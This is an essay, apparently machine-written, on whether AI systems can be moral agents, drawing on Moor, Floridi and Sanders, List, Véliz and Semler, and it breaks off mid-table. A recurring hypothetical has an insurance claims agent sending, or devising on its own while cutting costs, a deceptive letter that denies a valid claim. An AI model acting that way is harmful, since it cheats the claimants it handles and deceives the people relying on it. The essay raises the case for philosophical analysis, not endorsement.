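# Whether AI systems can be moral agents, and what can be settled before they are

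## What a moral agent is, and four ways a machine can be ethical

A moral agent is a being that can act for moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does. Adult humans are the standard example. Machine ethics studies how machines could follow or reason about ethics, and whether they should. One of its questions is whether a machine could be a moral agent. Philosophers and computer scientists argued over this for decades with very little to test. Companies now sell AI agents, which are AI systems, usually built on a language model, that carry out tasks by taking actions with little supervision. Some of those tasks put other people's money, health and privacy at stake.

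Suppose an insurer uses such an agent to handle claims for water damage. A woman's kitchen has flooded. Her policy covers burst pipes but not slow leaks, and the file contains her plumber's report, which describes a burst pipe. The company has instructed the agent to answer every claim above a certain sum with a letter blaming a slow leak, and to pay only the customers who object, so the agent cheats her if it sends the letter.

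We can ask whether the agent's next action is legal, whether it is fair, whether it respects her rights and whether it shows good judgment, and the answers can differ. An insurer generally may not lie about why it refuses a claim, so a law-abiding agent holds the letter back. But if the company had delayed the claim until a filing deadline passed, refusing to pay might be legal and still unfair. The agent might also pay her in full but fail to respect her rights, by first reading private messages that the small print entitled the company to see. An agent shows good judgment if it reaches a sound decision from the considerations that matter, including the plumber's report, the harm to her and the company's legitimate interest in catching false claims. A crude filter that blocked every letter containing the words "slow leak" would protect her without using any judgment.

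Is the agent responsible? If the letter goes out, it is easy to blame the managers who wrote the instruction. But if the agent comes up with the same trick without the instruction, while cutting costs, it may be hard to find any person who deserves the blame. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

### Agents, moral agents and moral patients

Calling a machine an "agent" settles none of this. Facal (2026) observes in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, a report on a symposium of the Canadian research consortium IVADO, that people now apply the word to machines very freely. In philosophy, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* defines an agent very generally as a being with the capacity to act. The philosopher Christian List gives a more exact definition in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021). An agent, on his account, has states that represent how things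 are, states that motivate it towards how it would like things to be, and the ability to act on its surroundings in line with both. For example, someone who wants tea and believes there is tea in the kitchen goes to the kitchen. The claims software plausibly passes this test, because it represents the policy and the damage, has the goal of closing the file, and sends letters. A dog passes too, and on some minimal accounts, which the philosopher Jen Semler mentions, even a bacterium is an agent.

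Moral agency requires more, though writers disagree about what. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, collects several definitions that philosophers have used more or less interchangeably. These define a moral agent as a being that others expect to meet moral demands, one that acts competently in moral matters, or one that is open to praise and blame. A machine might be competent and still not be a fit target for blame, so the choice of definition can decide whether machines qualify before anyone has examined one. Semler uses a demanding definition, under which a moral agent can act from moral reasons and be morally responsible for its actions.

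An agent need not be a moral agent. A toddler who pulls the cat's tail to see it jump is acting, but Semler does not count toddlers as moral agents because they lack moral concepts such as wrongness. Toddlers and infants are still moral patients, beings whose treatment matters morally for its own sake, so someone who hurts an infant wrongs the infant and not just its parents.

Companies are the best candidate for a moral agent that is not a moral patient. List argues that they are agents because social scientists cannot make sense of what firms and states do without treating them as agents with goals, and when we cannot explain something without attributing a property to it, we have provisional reason to think it really has that property. To be a moral agent, a company must also be able to judge its own options as right or wrong and respond to those judgments. List thinks a well-organised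 corporation can do this through its compliance department or ethics committee. Outsiders can challenge its conduct with reasons and get reasons back, which they cannot do with a dog.

Many philosophers think that whether a company is also a moral patient depends on whether it can feel anything. They call this phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience, meaning that there is something it is like to be in a given state. Feeling a burn is such an experience, and so is seeing a square, even though seeing a square is neither painful nor pleasant. Phenomenal consciousness differs from access consciousness, which means that information is available for use in reasoning and memory. Semler separates the two with the philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that functions exactly as a human does but feels nothing. It would scream and pull its hand off a hot stove without feeling pain. The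 claims agent has at least something like access consciousness, since the plumber's report can shape its reply, but whether it has subjective experience remains open.

Companies probably have no experiences of their own, according to a tentative argument by List (2018), in *What is it like to be a group agent?*. He draws on integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to the way a system integrates information. If he is right, and if moral patients must have experiences, then a company can do wrong but nobody can wrong it for its own sake. (List would still give companies some legal rights, because they could not do their work without them.)

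A company contains conscious people, so, as Semler points out, anyone who thinks moral agency requires consciousness can say that the company gets its agency from them. List replies that what matters is whether the company as a whole can give and respond to reasons, however it does so. That may be true, but software has no members. The company example is therefore better evidence that the two concepts differ than that a machine could be a moral agent without being conscious, which is a separate dispute.

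### The origins of machine ethics

In 1940 Isaac Asimov was tired of stories in which robots destroy their creators, so he began writing about robots with three laws imprinted on their brains. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm; it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law; and it must protect itself unless doing so conflicts with either of the other two. *A Question of Responsibility* (Waldrop, 1987) recounts that Asimov thought of the laws as engineering safeguards. The term "machine ethics" also comes from that article, which appeared in *AI Magazine*.

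Machine ethics took shape as a field in 2005, at a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, where the papers included one on Asimov's laws and another on a mobile robot run on utilitarian principles (AAAI, 2005). Two of the field's founders, the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson, edited a 2011 collection of essays on it. *Machine Ethics* separates the subject from the older ethics of computer use. When a machine is just a tool, its user is responsible for using it well, but once it runs for long periods without anyone steering it, some of the ethics has to be built into the machine.

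They illustrate this with a demonstration video of a robot that does little more than set and give reminders. It asks a woman whether she has taken her medicine, tells her to show it the empty pillbox and lectures her on the importance of taking her pills, while a relative watches over the internet, perhaps without her knowledge. Even a robot this simple raises questions of autonomy and privacy.

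### Moor's four kinds of ethical machine

The field's most influential vocabulary comes from James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, who set it out in 2006 and revised it over the next few years. *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, a popular version from 2009, has his most vivid examples. Moor counts software as well as hardware as "robots".

Ethical impact agents are machines whose actions have ethical consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. Examples include a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time and the robot jockeys that ride racing camels in Qatar, which reduce the demand for exploited children. The ethical character of such a machine can change even if the machine doesn't. Moor imagines a program that compares dates using only the last two digits of the year. It works until the end of 1999, then treats later dates as earlier ones, at which point he calls it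 an unethical impact agent.

An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations, usually about safety or security, built into its design. Moor's examples are the cockpit device that warns pilots when the ground is close, and the cash machine that checks the account and pays out the right amount. The cash machine's designers had theft in mind, though the machine itself has no concept of it. A home computer that a virus has configured to send spam is an implicit unethical agent.

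An explicit ethical agent can identify ethical information in a variety of situations and work out what to do, even when principles conflict. Moor had to take his examples from fiction. Robby, the robot in the 1956 film *Forbidden Planet*, cannot kill a human even under orders, and Asimov's robots consult their laws before they act. These robots are explicit ethical agents because they reason from principles, good or bad. Moor did not think Asimov's laws were good ethics. A household robot that took the First Law literally might leave to roam the world preventing harm, or obstruct any of its owner's plans that carried a risk. He suggested disaster relief as a real use for explicit ethical agents. The human response to Hurricane Katrina was badly incompetent, and a machine might have decided more fairly whom to help first.

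Full ethical agents, such as normal adult humans, make ethical judgments too, and they have consciousness, free will and intentionality (the capacity to have mental states that are about something). Moor thought researchers could work on machine ethics without settling whether a robot could ever be a full ethical agent, and he recommended that they aim for explicit ethical agents.

Moor's labels can mislead. A watch has no goals or beliefs, so by List's conditions it is not an agent. An explicit ethical agent is not automatically a moral agent either. Moor would hold such a machine only causally responsible for a bad result, meaning that people would trace the result to it and then repair or reprogram it. Only his full ethical agents match the demanding definition of a moral agent.

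### Acting according to ethics and acting from it

In Moor's view, explicit ethical agents can act *from* ethics, while simpler machines only act *according to* it. Immanuel Kant drew a similar contrast. A shopkeeper who charges a child the fair price because honesty is good for business acts in conformity with duty, while one who charges it because it is fair acts from duty. In the insurance case, two agents might both hold back the letter, one because a filter matched the words "slow leak" and the other because the letter would deceive the claimant. An observer could tell them apart by rewording the lie to avoid those words, since the filter would then let the letter through.

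Moor wanted roughly this kind of practical evidence. Researchers could compare a machine's decisions with people's, or ask the machine to justify its decisions. He preferred asking for justifications because people often disagree about the right decision.

It is less clear what a machine needs in order to act from ethics, and Moor's wording on this changes. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, Moor (2007) wrote that an explicit ethical agent will have general principles "or at least act as if it had" them. He also conceded that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be "only a matter of degree". The 2009 version omits both qualifications, though it is unclear whether Moor or an editor chose to drop them. If "as if" stands, acting from ethics is a pattern in behaviour, and a thorough enough imitation would count. Otherwise, someone has to explain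 what it means for a machine to really have a principle.

Moor borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which treats a system as if it had beliefs and desires wherever this helps to predict what it does. Moor adds that one can use the stance purely as a tool, without assuming that the system really has beliefs. List is stricter and treats successful prediction of this sort as good evidence of agency, but not as what makes something an agent.

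Machines that learn make the lower boundary even harder to draw. Anderson and Anderson report that some critics place neural networks that have learned ethical behaviour in a grey area between implicit and explicit ethical agents. Such a network may respond sensibly to a new case, though nobody can identify the principle it applied. Susan Leigh Anderson wants an ethical machine to be able to justify its behaviour by citing an acceptable principle that it actually used.

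Moor does not address a problem with the upper boundary, between explicit and full ethical agents. He lists intentionality as a feature of full ethical agents, yet he describes explicit agents as believing in ethical principles and wanting to do the right thing. If those beliefs and desires are real, explicit agents already have one of the features that was supposed to set humans apart. If they are only a convenient way of talking, it is hard to see what acting from ethics adds to acting according to it.

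### How developers make a language-model agent

The core of a system like the claims agent is a language model, a very large neural network. Developers first train it to predict text, using an enormous collection that includes books, web pages and computer code. For each stretch of text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, and an algorithm then adjusts the network's billions of numerical settings to make the one that actually came next slightly more probable. Over trillions of repetitions, the predictions become very good. Developers don't write in a rule about insurance fraud, but the network cannot predict human writing well without picking up much of what people have written about fraud in court judgments, novels, letters of complaint and the advice swindlers give each other. After this stage, the model can continue either an honest letter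 or a dishonest one.

Further training makes some of those continuations far more likely than others. People write sample answers, or compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, and developers use these comparisons to train a second model that scores answers. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model towards answers that score well. Some developers also write a document, sometimes called a constitution, that sets out principles in ordinary language on matters such as honesty and when to refuse a request. A model uses the document to criticise and revise draft answers, or to pick the better of two, and the developers train on the results. To make an agent, they also train the model on long tasks and connect it to tools, so that it can open a file or send a message, receive the result and choose its next step. The insurer's instructions come after all this training, as more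 text for the model to read.

Early machine ethics mostly aimed for systems whose principles were far easier to inspect. The Andersons' elder-care program, EthEl, decided when to remind a patient to take medicine and when to report a refusal to a doctor or other overseer. It scored each option from −2 to +2 on each of three duties: avoiding harm, doing good and respecting the patient's autonomy. It then applied a principle for cases where the duties conflict. A learning program had derived this principle from four cases on which ethicists agreed, but people had chosen the duties and the scale. The principle fits in a sentence: the program should challenge a patient's refusal if the refusal is not fully autonomous and would either do any harm or forfeit a great benefit. Anyone can read that and object to it. A language model's principles can't be read off its billions of settings in this way,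 and a written constitution records its developers' aims, which may differ from what the training produced.

According to List, constraints that programmers write in advance are easier to verify, while training on examples may come closer to human moral judgment but is harder to check before the system is used. The training he pictured was narrow. A self-driving car, for example, might learn from thousands of traffic situations, each paired with the morally desirable response. A language model learns from text on nearly everything, so it can apply ideas about honesty from outside insurance to the plumber's report.

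Such a system's place on Moor's scale is disputed. Czyszczoń (2025), in *Artificial intelligence as a moral agent*, classes most current AI applications as implicit ethical agents because their moral behaviour consists of hard-coded safety constraints. That description fits a filter that the insurer might put around its claims agent, but it fits the language model inside badly. The model can refuse to send the letter, explain that the letter would deceive the claimant and cite the plumber's report, even though no programmer wrote a rule for the case. That is enough to make it an explicit ethical agent on Moor's 2007 wording. It would not satisfy Susan Leigh Anderson, because the explanation alone cannot show that the principle it cites produced the refusal.

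## Whether moral agency can be defined by what a system does

When the claims agent refuses to send the letter and cites a principle, it is hard to confirm that the principle produced the refusal. One way to avoid this problem is to define moral agency so that it does not depend on what produced the refusal. Moor left room for such a definition because, as the survey *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020) notes, he never defined what a moral agent is. The philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist J. W. Sanders supplied one in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), which argues for a "mind-less morality" in which a system can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility. This is far weaker than the definition under which a moral agent acts from moral reasons and answers for its acts, and critics doubt that the two describe the same thing. Floridi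 restated the argument with detailed examples in *The Ethics of Information* (2013).

### Choosing what to observe

Some questions can't be answered until someone decides what counts as evidence. Alan Turing asked whether a machine could pass for a person in an exchange of typed messages, rather than defining intelligence. Letting the judge look behind the screen would change the test. Floridi and Sanders call this choice of what counts as evidence a level of abstraction, meaning a list of the only features an observer takes into account.

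If the list contains only whether something affects its surroundings, a person counts as an agent, but so does an earthquake. To exclude the earthquake, Floridi and Sanders add three criteria. An agent must be interactive, so that it and its environment act on each other. It must be autonomous, which means only that it can change its own state without an immediate outside prompt. It must also be adaptable, so that its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state. Even a pendulum is autonomous in this sense. Behdadi and Munthe (2020) call this kind of autonomy "independence" in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, because philosophers usually mean much more by autonomy.

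Floridi illustrates the criteria with Menace, a machine made of matchboxes that plays noughts and crosses. Donald Michie described it in 1961. It has 304 boxes, one for each position it can face, and the coloured beads in each box stand for the possible moves. To make a move, the operator draws a bead at random from the box for the current position. After a loss, the operator removes the beads drawn during the game. After a draw, the operator returns each bead to its box with one more of the same colour, and after a win, with three more. With these changes, Menace eventually stops losing.

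Someone who watches a single game sees Menace respond to its opponent and make unpredictable moves, but cannot see it learn. Someone who watches a whole tournament sees its play improve, so at that level Menace meets all three criteria and is an agent. But someone who can also see the beads and read the instructions sees that the instructions never change. At that level, Floridi says, Menace is not adaptable and so not an agent.

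People choose a level for a purpose and have to justify that purpose, so he does not conclude that every choice of level is acceptable. Most users of commercial software cannot read its code, for example, so he thinks a level that hides the code is appropriate for them.

This part of the account is hard to accept, because it means that a company could stop its software from being an agent by publishing the code. A dog that has learned to open a gate has still learned it even if a neuroscientist can trace every change in its brain. Floridi warns against denying that something is a moral agent just because its behaviour can be traced back to a designer, since neuroscience might one day trace our behaviour back in a similar way. The better view is that a system can learn even if we can fully explain how it does so. Menace adapts, and the person who watched one game had too little evidence to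 tell.

### From agents to moral agents

The step to morality is short. An agent is a moral agent, on this definition, if it is capable of actions that can cause moral good or evil. (Floridi has an unusual theory of evil as the destruction or impoverishment of anything that exists, but the argument works with more familiar ideas of harm.)

Floridi asks us to imagine watching two carers, H and W, through a hospital's security camera. Both monitor a patient, make flexible decisions and revise their procedures in light of earlier treatments. H kills the patient and W cures her. One is human and the other is software, and the observer can't tell which. He infers that if the human is a moral agent, so is the software.

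To separate good agents from bad ones, people pick something measurable and set a threshold for how much deviation to tolerate. An agent is good as long as it stays within that threshold. For a spam filter that learns its user's preferences, the measure could be the percentage of messages it misfiles. For a hospital thermostat, it could be the gap between how well the patients are and how well they ought to be. Floridi doubts that anyone could write such a formula for human beings. Even for machines, people make the ethical judgment when they choose the threshold.

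Accountability also differs from responsibility. An agent is accountable for a harm if it is the source of the harm. It is responsible, and deserves blame, only if it also had the relevant intentions or knowledge. Oedipus killed his father and married his mother without knowing who they were, so Floridi counts him as accountable but not responsible. If the claims agent invents the slow-leak letter while cutting costs, it is accountable in the same sense.

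Here is how the criteria sort five cases:

| | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptable | Moral agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | No | Unclear | No |
| Cash machine | Yes | Barely | No | No |
| Dog | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Company | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claims agent | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a record of earlier work | Yes |

Floridi classes an ordinary thermostat as adaptable in one place and a hospital thermostat as not adaptable in another. Either way, neither is an agent on his account, because neither is autonomous. A thermostat that could act unprompted and revise its own criteria would be an agent, and it would be a moral agent if it looked after patients.

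Floridi does not discuss cash machines, but under the definitions a cash machine is not a moral agent, even if it keeps someone's rent money. It responds to cards and codes, and it cancels a transaction after a minute without input, which makes it about as autonomous as a pendulum. But its rules stay the same however many customers it serves. A spam filter that learns does qualify. Search-and-rescue dogs qualify because they learn and save lives, even though Floridi accepts that the search is only a game to them. Companies qualify because they revise their strategies and can do good or harm.

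The claims agent reads files, sends letters and works through many steps on one instruction. Its adaptability is less obvious. The network's settings normally stay fixed while it works, but the text it works from keeps growing, and a customer's complaint or a saved note can change how it handles the next claim. If it starts every claim with a blank record, it can adapt only within a claim. An engineer who knew the settings and every word of the text would see a fixed procedure, as with the matchboxes. If a system still counts as learning once we can explain how it learns, the agent adapts. Floridi and Sanders would then have to call it a moral agent, since it can cheat people through the letters it sends.

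### Three objections

A definition that counts spam filters as moral agents seems too broad. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the general difficulty for machine ethics: weak notions of "having an ethics" leave out things normally thought necessary, such as reflection, while strong ones may fit no existing machine. Even Menace can qualify as a moral agent in a case Floridi imagines, where it is part of a commercial computer game and would behave unethically by losing too often, because the player would get a false idea of his own skill.

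Floridi and Sanders accept a larger class of moral agents as the "cost" of their approach. Floridi adds that most things are not agents at any level of abstraction, such as the magnetic strip that holds a knife to a kitchen wall. This shows that the definition excludes some things, but not that it draws the line in the right place. It puts a spam filter and a nurse in the same class, though only the nurse can ask whether it is wrong to keep letters from a patient.

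Others object that Floridi and Sanders are describing something other than moral agency. Behdadi and Munthe contrast Floridi and Sanders's view with a "standard view", whose main defender in this debate is the philosopher Deborah Johnson. For Johnson, behaviour counts as action only if the agent's own beliefs and desires cause it and give the agent a reason for it. Defenders of the standard view usually require conscious experience as well. Someone who holds this view can accept the whole description of spam filters and still think "moral agent" is the wrong name for them.

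Floridi replies that nobody has privileged access to another's intentions, so we should judge agents by what we can observe. But this confuses how we detect something with what it is. A doctor may diagnose an infection from a fever, but the fever is only a sign of it. Behdadi and Munthe describe a proposal by Johansson that avoids this mistake. Under this proposal, moral agency may well require mental states, and we should treat whoever shows the usual outward signs of those states as if they had them.

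The three criteria are also poor signs of moral agency, because none of them concerns moral reasons. An honest claims handler, a fraudster and a baby all meet them equally well. A better test for moral reasons would be to change the morally relevant facts and see whether the conduct changes.

The objection Floridi takes most seriously is that moral agency has no point without responsibility, so there is no reason to call the filter a moral agent if nobody can sensibly blame it. He answers that morality involves more than blame, since parents correct small children long before anyone holds the children responsible. He also sees a practical benefit in treating software as a moral agent. Teams build software from other people's components and keep changing it after release, so a search for the guilty individual may never end. It may be better to accept that the software is the source of the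 harm and deal with it directly, as an antivirus program repairs, quarantines or deletes an infected file.

We can correct a harmful system without calling it a moral agent, as manufacturers do when they recall cars with faulty brakes. Floridi compares re-engineering a harmful program to building higher banks against a flood, which doesn't require a theory of the river's agency. Calling software the source of an evil could also give the company that uses it, such as an insurer, a way to avoid blame, though Floridi does say that engineers remain responsible for what they design. In *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf argue that even a program that rewrites itself could not free its designer from responsibility, because the designer's constraints still influence how it changes.

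Floridi's approach does raise one good question. If the insurer runs ten thousand copies of the agent and one starts sending dishonest letters, should the insurer switch off that copy or all of them? If the copies behave identically, the reason for switching off one applies to all, but copies that learn may now behave differently from each other. That is a reason to treat adaptable systems differently from cash machines, whether or not we call them moral agents.

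### Companies that judge their own actions

List, who developed his theory of group agency with the philosopher Philip Pettit, also defines agency independently of what a system is made of. He says it can run on biological, electronic or social "hardware", and that a company is in effect an artificial intelligence made of people. But he requires a moral agent to be able to judge its own options, which is a stricter condition than any that Floridi and Sanders set. His definition therefore excludes the dog and the spam filter but still includes a well-organised company.

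Are the company's judgments just its directors' judgments? Suppose three directors must decide whether the company should pay for the flooded kitchen. They agree that it should if, and only if, the pipe burst and the policy was in force.

| | Did the pipe burst? | Was the policy in force? | Should we pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
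| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent but the majority is not, so the company must overrule the majority on at least one question to hold a coherent position. If it follows the majority on the two factual questions, it pays, although two of the three directors think it shouldn't. List and Pettit prove more generally that a group often cannot be rational if it settles each question purely from its members' views on that question. In extreme cases, the group holds a view that no member holds.

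*Group Responsibility* (List, 2019) argues that some organisations bear responsibility over and above what their members bear. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, yet the law held nobody responsible to a fitting degree.

List admits that he has no equivalent theorem for AI systems, but he thinks he doesn't need one. The directors' views, together with the company's procedures, determine what the company thinks, so someone has to show that the company is more than its directors. But a programmer only causes the software to exist, much as parents cause a child to exist. The comparison supports only the conclusion that, if a company can be a moral agent, electronic hardware is no barrier in principle. Someone still has to show that each system can make moral judgments and act on them. The claims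 agent's refusal to send the letter is some evidence that it can, but a spam filter provides no such evidence.

### Basic, autonomous and moral agency

In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) divide agency into levels. Basic agency is goal-directed action that responds to the surroundings, such as a bacterium swimming towards food. Autonomous agents can also set their own goals, choose between worthwhile options and examine their own values. Moral agents can guide their behaviour by moral requirements and deserve blame if they ignore them.

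Formosa and colleagues deny that current AI systems have even basic agency. They argue that these systems pursue objectives people fixed in advance, cannot learn in real time from what happens to them, and lack a body that engages with the world. One of their main examples is ChatGPT responding to prompts.

That is a poor description of what AI agents now do. A coding agent writes a program, runs it, reads the error message and rewrites the part that failed, sometimes trying several approaches before one works. Nobody programmed those steps in advance, and the goal may be something a user typed that morning. This looks like goal-directed action that responds to the surroundings. Formosa and colleagues could answer that the goal still came from someone else, but the bacterium didn't choose its goal either and can't revise it.

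A better contrast is that the bacterium acts to keep itself alive, while the coding agent loses nothing if the program never runs. If that difference is decisive, basic agency requires self-maintenance, and no amount of flexibility can substitute for it. That would be a different argument from the complaint that AI systems are rigid.

Their case is stronger about autonomous agency. They compare AI systems to people brought up under severe oppression, who cannot revise the values that others imposed on them. A language-model agent doesn't choose its line of work. It can criticise a principle in its instructions, and sometimes it refuses to follow one, but criticism in one conversation does not change the values it starts the next one with. Lasting changes usually come from the developers' training.

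They nevertheless allow that future systems might have a limited moral agency if they could weigh conflicting principles across a wide range of new cases. They suggest that such a system would be a moral agent without being a moral patient if it had no experiences. Floridi had thought that such a pure agent would have to be supernatural, like Aristotle's God, which affects the world but can't be affected by anything.

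### Asking about practices instead

Behdadi and Munthe think the debate has stalled. Its participants mean different things by "moral agent", and neither side offers much help to a hospital or insurer deciding how to use a machine. They would ask instead how far machines should take part in practices that normally assume moral agency, such as people holding one another responsible. In principle, people could answer that question without using the term "moral agent".

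In practice, the insurer must decide whether the claims agent may refuse a claim in its own name, whether it must give the claimant reasons that she can challenge, and whether a manager has to read its objection to an instruction before overruling it. People who disagree about Floridi and Sanders could still agree on the answers. The agent's capacities remain relevant, because letting the claimant challenge its reasons would be pointless if no challenge could change its decision.

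Behdadi and Munthe also suggest that, when in doubt, we should risk treating some machines as moral agents when they aren't, rather than risk excluding real ones. This is too hasty as a general rule, because the sensible precaution differs from one practice to another. Reading the agent's objections takes the insurer little effort, but letting the agent carry the responsibility could leave the claimant without compensation. List wants regulators to prevent this, so that nobody can escape liability by saying "the algorithm did it".

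Their approach also faces what they call the demarcation problem. A rule strict enough to keep machines out of a practice may exclude some people who belong in it, and loosening the rule to include them may let machines in. Suppose the insurer accepts objections to a decision only from those who can justify them in words. Some people with severe intellectual disabilities could then no longer object, but the claims agent still could.

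## Whether a moral agent must be conscious

A rule that admits the claims agent because it can argue, and shuts out a person because she can't, seems to ignore something important. She can suffer, while the software, as far as anyone knows, feels nothing. Many philosophers think that a being with no feelings cannot be a moral agent at all, however well it argues. Their arguments share a form:

1. A moral agent must have a certain capacity, C.
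2. Nothing can have C without phenomenal consciousness.
3. Machines are not phenomenally conscious.
4. Therefore, machines are not moral agents.

The third premise is plausible for current machines and much less certain for future ones. Rousse (2026), in *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness*, thinks today's language models are highly unlikely to have the unified stream of experience that people have. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) describes a deep disagreement about later systems between biological naturalists, who regard consciousness as a biological phenomenon, and computational functionalists, who think it does not depend on what a system is made of. Researchers also disagree about which tests for consciousness would count. If the third premise is true only of current machines, the conclusion holds only for them too.

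The second premise matters more here because, if it is false, we could find out whether a machine is a moral agent without first knowing whether it is conscious.

### Three versions of the argument

In *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* (2009), the philosopher Kenneth Einar Himma starts from accountability and names two capacities that a moral agent needs, free choice and knowledge of right and wrong. To have the second, an agent must understand concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible", grasp basic principles such as the one against harming innocent people, notice which facts make a principle relevant, and apply it correctly in clear cases. For example, someone who knows that killing is wrong must also see that the rule covers firing a loaded gun at a person's head.

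Himma acknowledges that nothing on this list mentions experience, but he thinks each capacity presupposes it. Semler reads him as holding that deliberation and understanding both require consciousness. Himma also argues from praise and blame, which he considers rational only towards beings that can feel states such as pride and shame.

Véliz (2021) argues in *Moral zombies* that the crucial capacity for moral agency is reasons-responsiveness, the ability to recognise reasons and decide differently when they differ. A moral zombie would give to charity, insult people and keep its promises just as we do, but it would never feel empathy or guilt. Suppose a woman asks a zombie to step off her foot because it hurts, and the zombie moves. Véliz doubts that it moved for that reason, since it has never felt pain. She thinks an agent can change what it does in response to a reason only if it can feel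 the reason's pull. For a being that feels nothing, values are just "items on a list", perhaps with a number for their weight. She argues that such a being cannot value anything and so cannot act for moral reasons.

Véliz requires a moral agent to be sentient, meaning able to feel pleasure and pain, so a being with only neutral experiences, such as seeing a square, would not qualify.

Some of Véliz's evidence is out of date. She wrote that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons, and that algorithms cannot assess the objectives people set for them. A claimant can now change the claims agent's decision by sending it a plumber's report, and the agent can object to the insurer's instruction. Véliz also claimed that no machine without sentience would identify ethical problems and respond adequately to them. Unless language models already have feelings, their ability to recognise the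 slow-leak letter as a deception counts against that claim. These points don't refute her main argument, because a moral zombie would also change its mind when given good reasons.

For the philosopher Raffaele Rodogno, C is the concept of wrongness. In a 2016 chapter that Semler discusses, he argues that we can use "morally wrong" correctly only if we understand when certain emotions are appropriate. He compares this with the concept of red. A blind woman with a device that identifies the light frequency of whatever she touches could draw most of the conclusions about colours that sighted people draw. But Rodogno thinks she would not grasp the connection between a colour and a mood, because that depends on what the colour looks like. He thinks a being without moral emotions would likewise miss part of what "wrong" means.

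### Action and moral concepts

Semler's reply began as part of an Oxford doctorate that Véliz and the philosopher Alison Hills supervised. Semler imagines engineers who ask a group of philosophers to help them build a robot that is a moral agent. The engineers can give it any capacity except consciousness. She thinks they could succeed, and defends this view by considering four capacities in turn.

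Semler starts with action, which she, like Deborah Johnson, ties to mental states such as beliefs and desires. She argues that an agent can have these states without feeling them. A woman who packs her passport for Zurich believes that Switzerland is a country, but holding that belief doesn't feel like anything. A teacher may want a marker to write on the whiteboard without having any feeling of wanting it.

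These examples show that a conscious person can have beliefs and desires she doesn't feel, but not that a being that never feels anything can have them. Semler points out that people drive without being aware of every press of the brake, but a driver still has to be awake. To extend the claim to beings without experience, Semler relies on the leading theories of belief, which identify beliefs with internal representations, patterns of behaviour, or states that have certain causes and effects. None of these theories requires a believer to have experiences. Her first step is therefore about as secure as those theories. It leaves open whether any existing machine has beliefs, and in her thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), Semler argues that none does.

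The second capacity is having moral concepts. Semler holds that an agent has a concept if it can use the concept accurately and in the sophisticated ways humans do. For example, an agent that can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute and dogs are scary. It must also be able to tell a moral rule, such as the rule against hitting classmates, from a convention, such as the rule about school uniform.

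We can think about other people's pain without feeling it. So although pain looks like the hardest moral concept for a machine to have, a nonconscious agent could know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that causing pain is bad and that pain changes how people act. Semler thinks this is enough for the agent to know its obligations.

She gives a similar answer about red. The blind woman may miss some inferences, but it is implausible that she lacks the concept altogether. Mary, an imaginary scientist, knows every physical fact about colour but has only ever lived in a black-and-white room. Philosophers disagree about whether she learns something when she first sees red, but they take for granted that she already had the concept of red. The blind woman can also learn that blue calms people and study why. She might guess that red suggests anger because it is associated with blood and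 fire.

A blind judge can rule that a driver went through a red light even though she has never seen red. Rodogno needs judgments of wrongness to be different, so that only an agent that has felt emotions can make them. His own account makes this hard to show, because knowing when an emotion is appropriate is not the same as feeling it. An agent could know that a cheated claimant has every right to be angry without ever having been angry. Rodogno also argues that people need emotions to acquire the concept of wrongness. That may be true of children, but Semler thinks another kind of agent could acquire it from examples or definitions.

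### Responding to moral reasons

Semler divides reasons-responsiveness into three abilities. In the case of the slow-leak letter, the agent must notice that the letter would deceive the claimant. It must count this as a reason against sending the letter, unlike a fraudster who notices the same fact. And it must be able to decide differently if given different facts, such as a plumber's report that did describe a slow leak.

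None of this obviously requires feeling. People often notice a moral problem because something upsets them, but they can also learn of it from a written description. Semler accepts that feelings usually help humans notice moral problems quickly and act on them. Feelings can also mislead us, especially when our own interests are at stake. She mentions the roboticist Ronald Arkin's argument that unmanned weapons might behave more ethically than soldiers because they feel no fear or frustration. If we learned that someone had made careful moral decisions without any feelings influencing her, we would not conclude that she had ignored the moral reasons.

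Semler's account also gives Véliz's zombie a reason to step off the woman's foot. It believes that standing there hurts her, and it wants not to hurt people. The reason is her pain, which the zombie does not have to feel. Some people are born unable to feel physical pain, and it would be odd to say that they can never step off someone's foot because they are hurting that person. Véliz could answer that these people have at least felt other unpleasant things.

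### Understanding why something is wrong

Someone might give every moral reason its proper weight by following a rulebook and still not understand why the reasons matter. Semler therefore adds moral understanding as a fourth capacity. She adopts Hills's 2009 account, in which understanding why something is so consists of six abilities.

Take the judgment that sending the slow-leak letter is wrong because it would trick the claimant out of money the company owes her. In a similar case, the agent could tell another claimant that a filing deadline has passed when it hasn't.

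| Ability | What the claims agent would have to do |
|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation | A manager explains that the letter would trick the claimant out of her money, and the agent sees how that makes it wrong |
| Explain it in its own words | The agent explains to a new employee why nobody should send the letter |
| Reach the judgment from the reason | It learns that the letter would trick her out of her money, and concludes that sending it is wrong |
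| Do the same in a similar case | It learns that a false deadline would make someone drop a valid claim, and concludes that inventing one is wrong |
| Find the reason from the judgment | It hears only that the letter is wrong, and identifies the deception rather than the cold tone |
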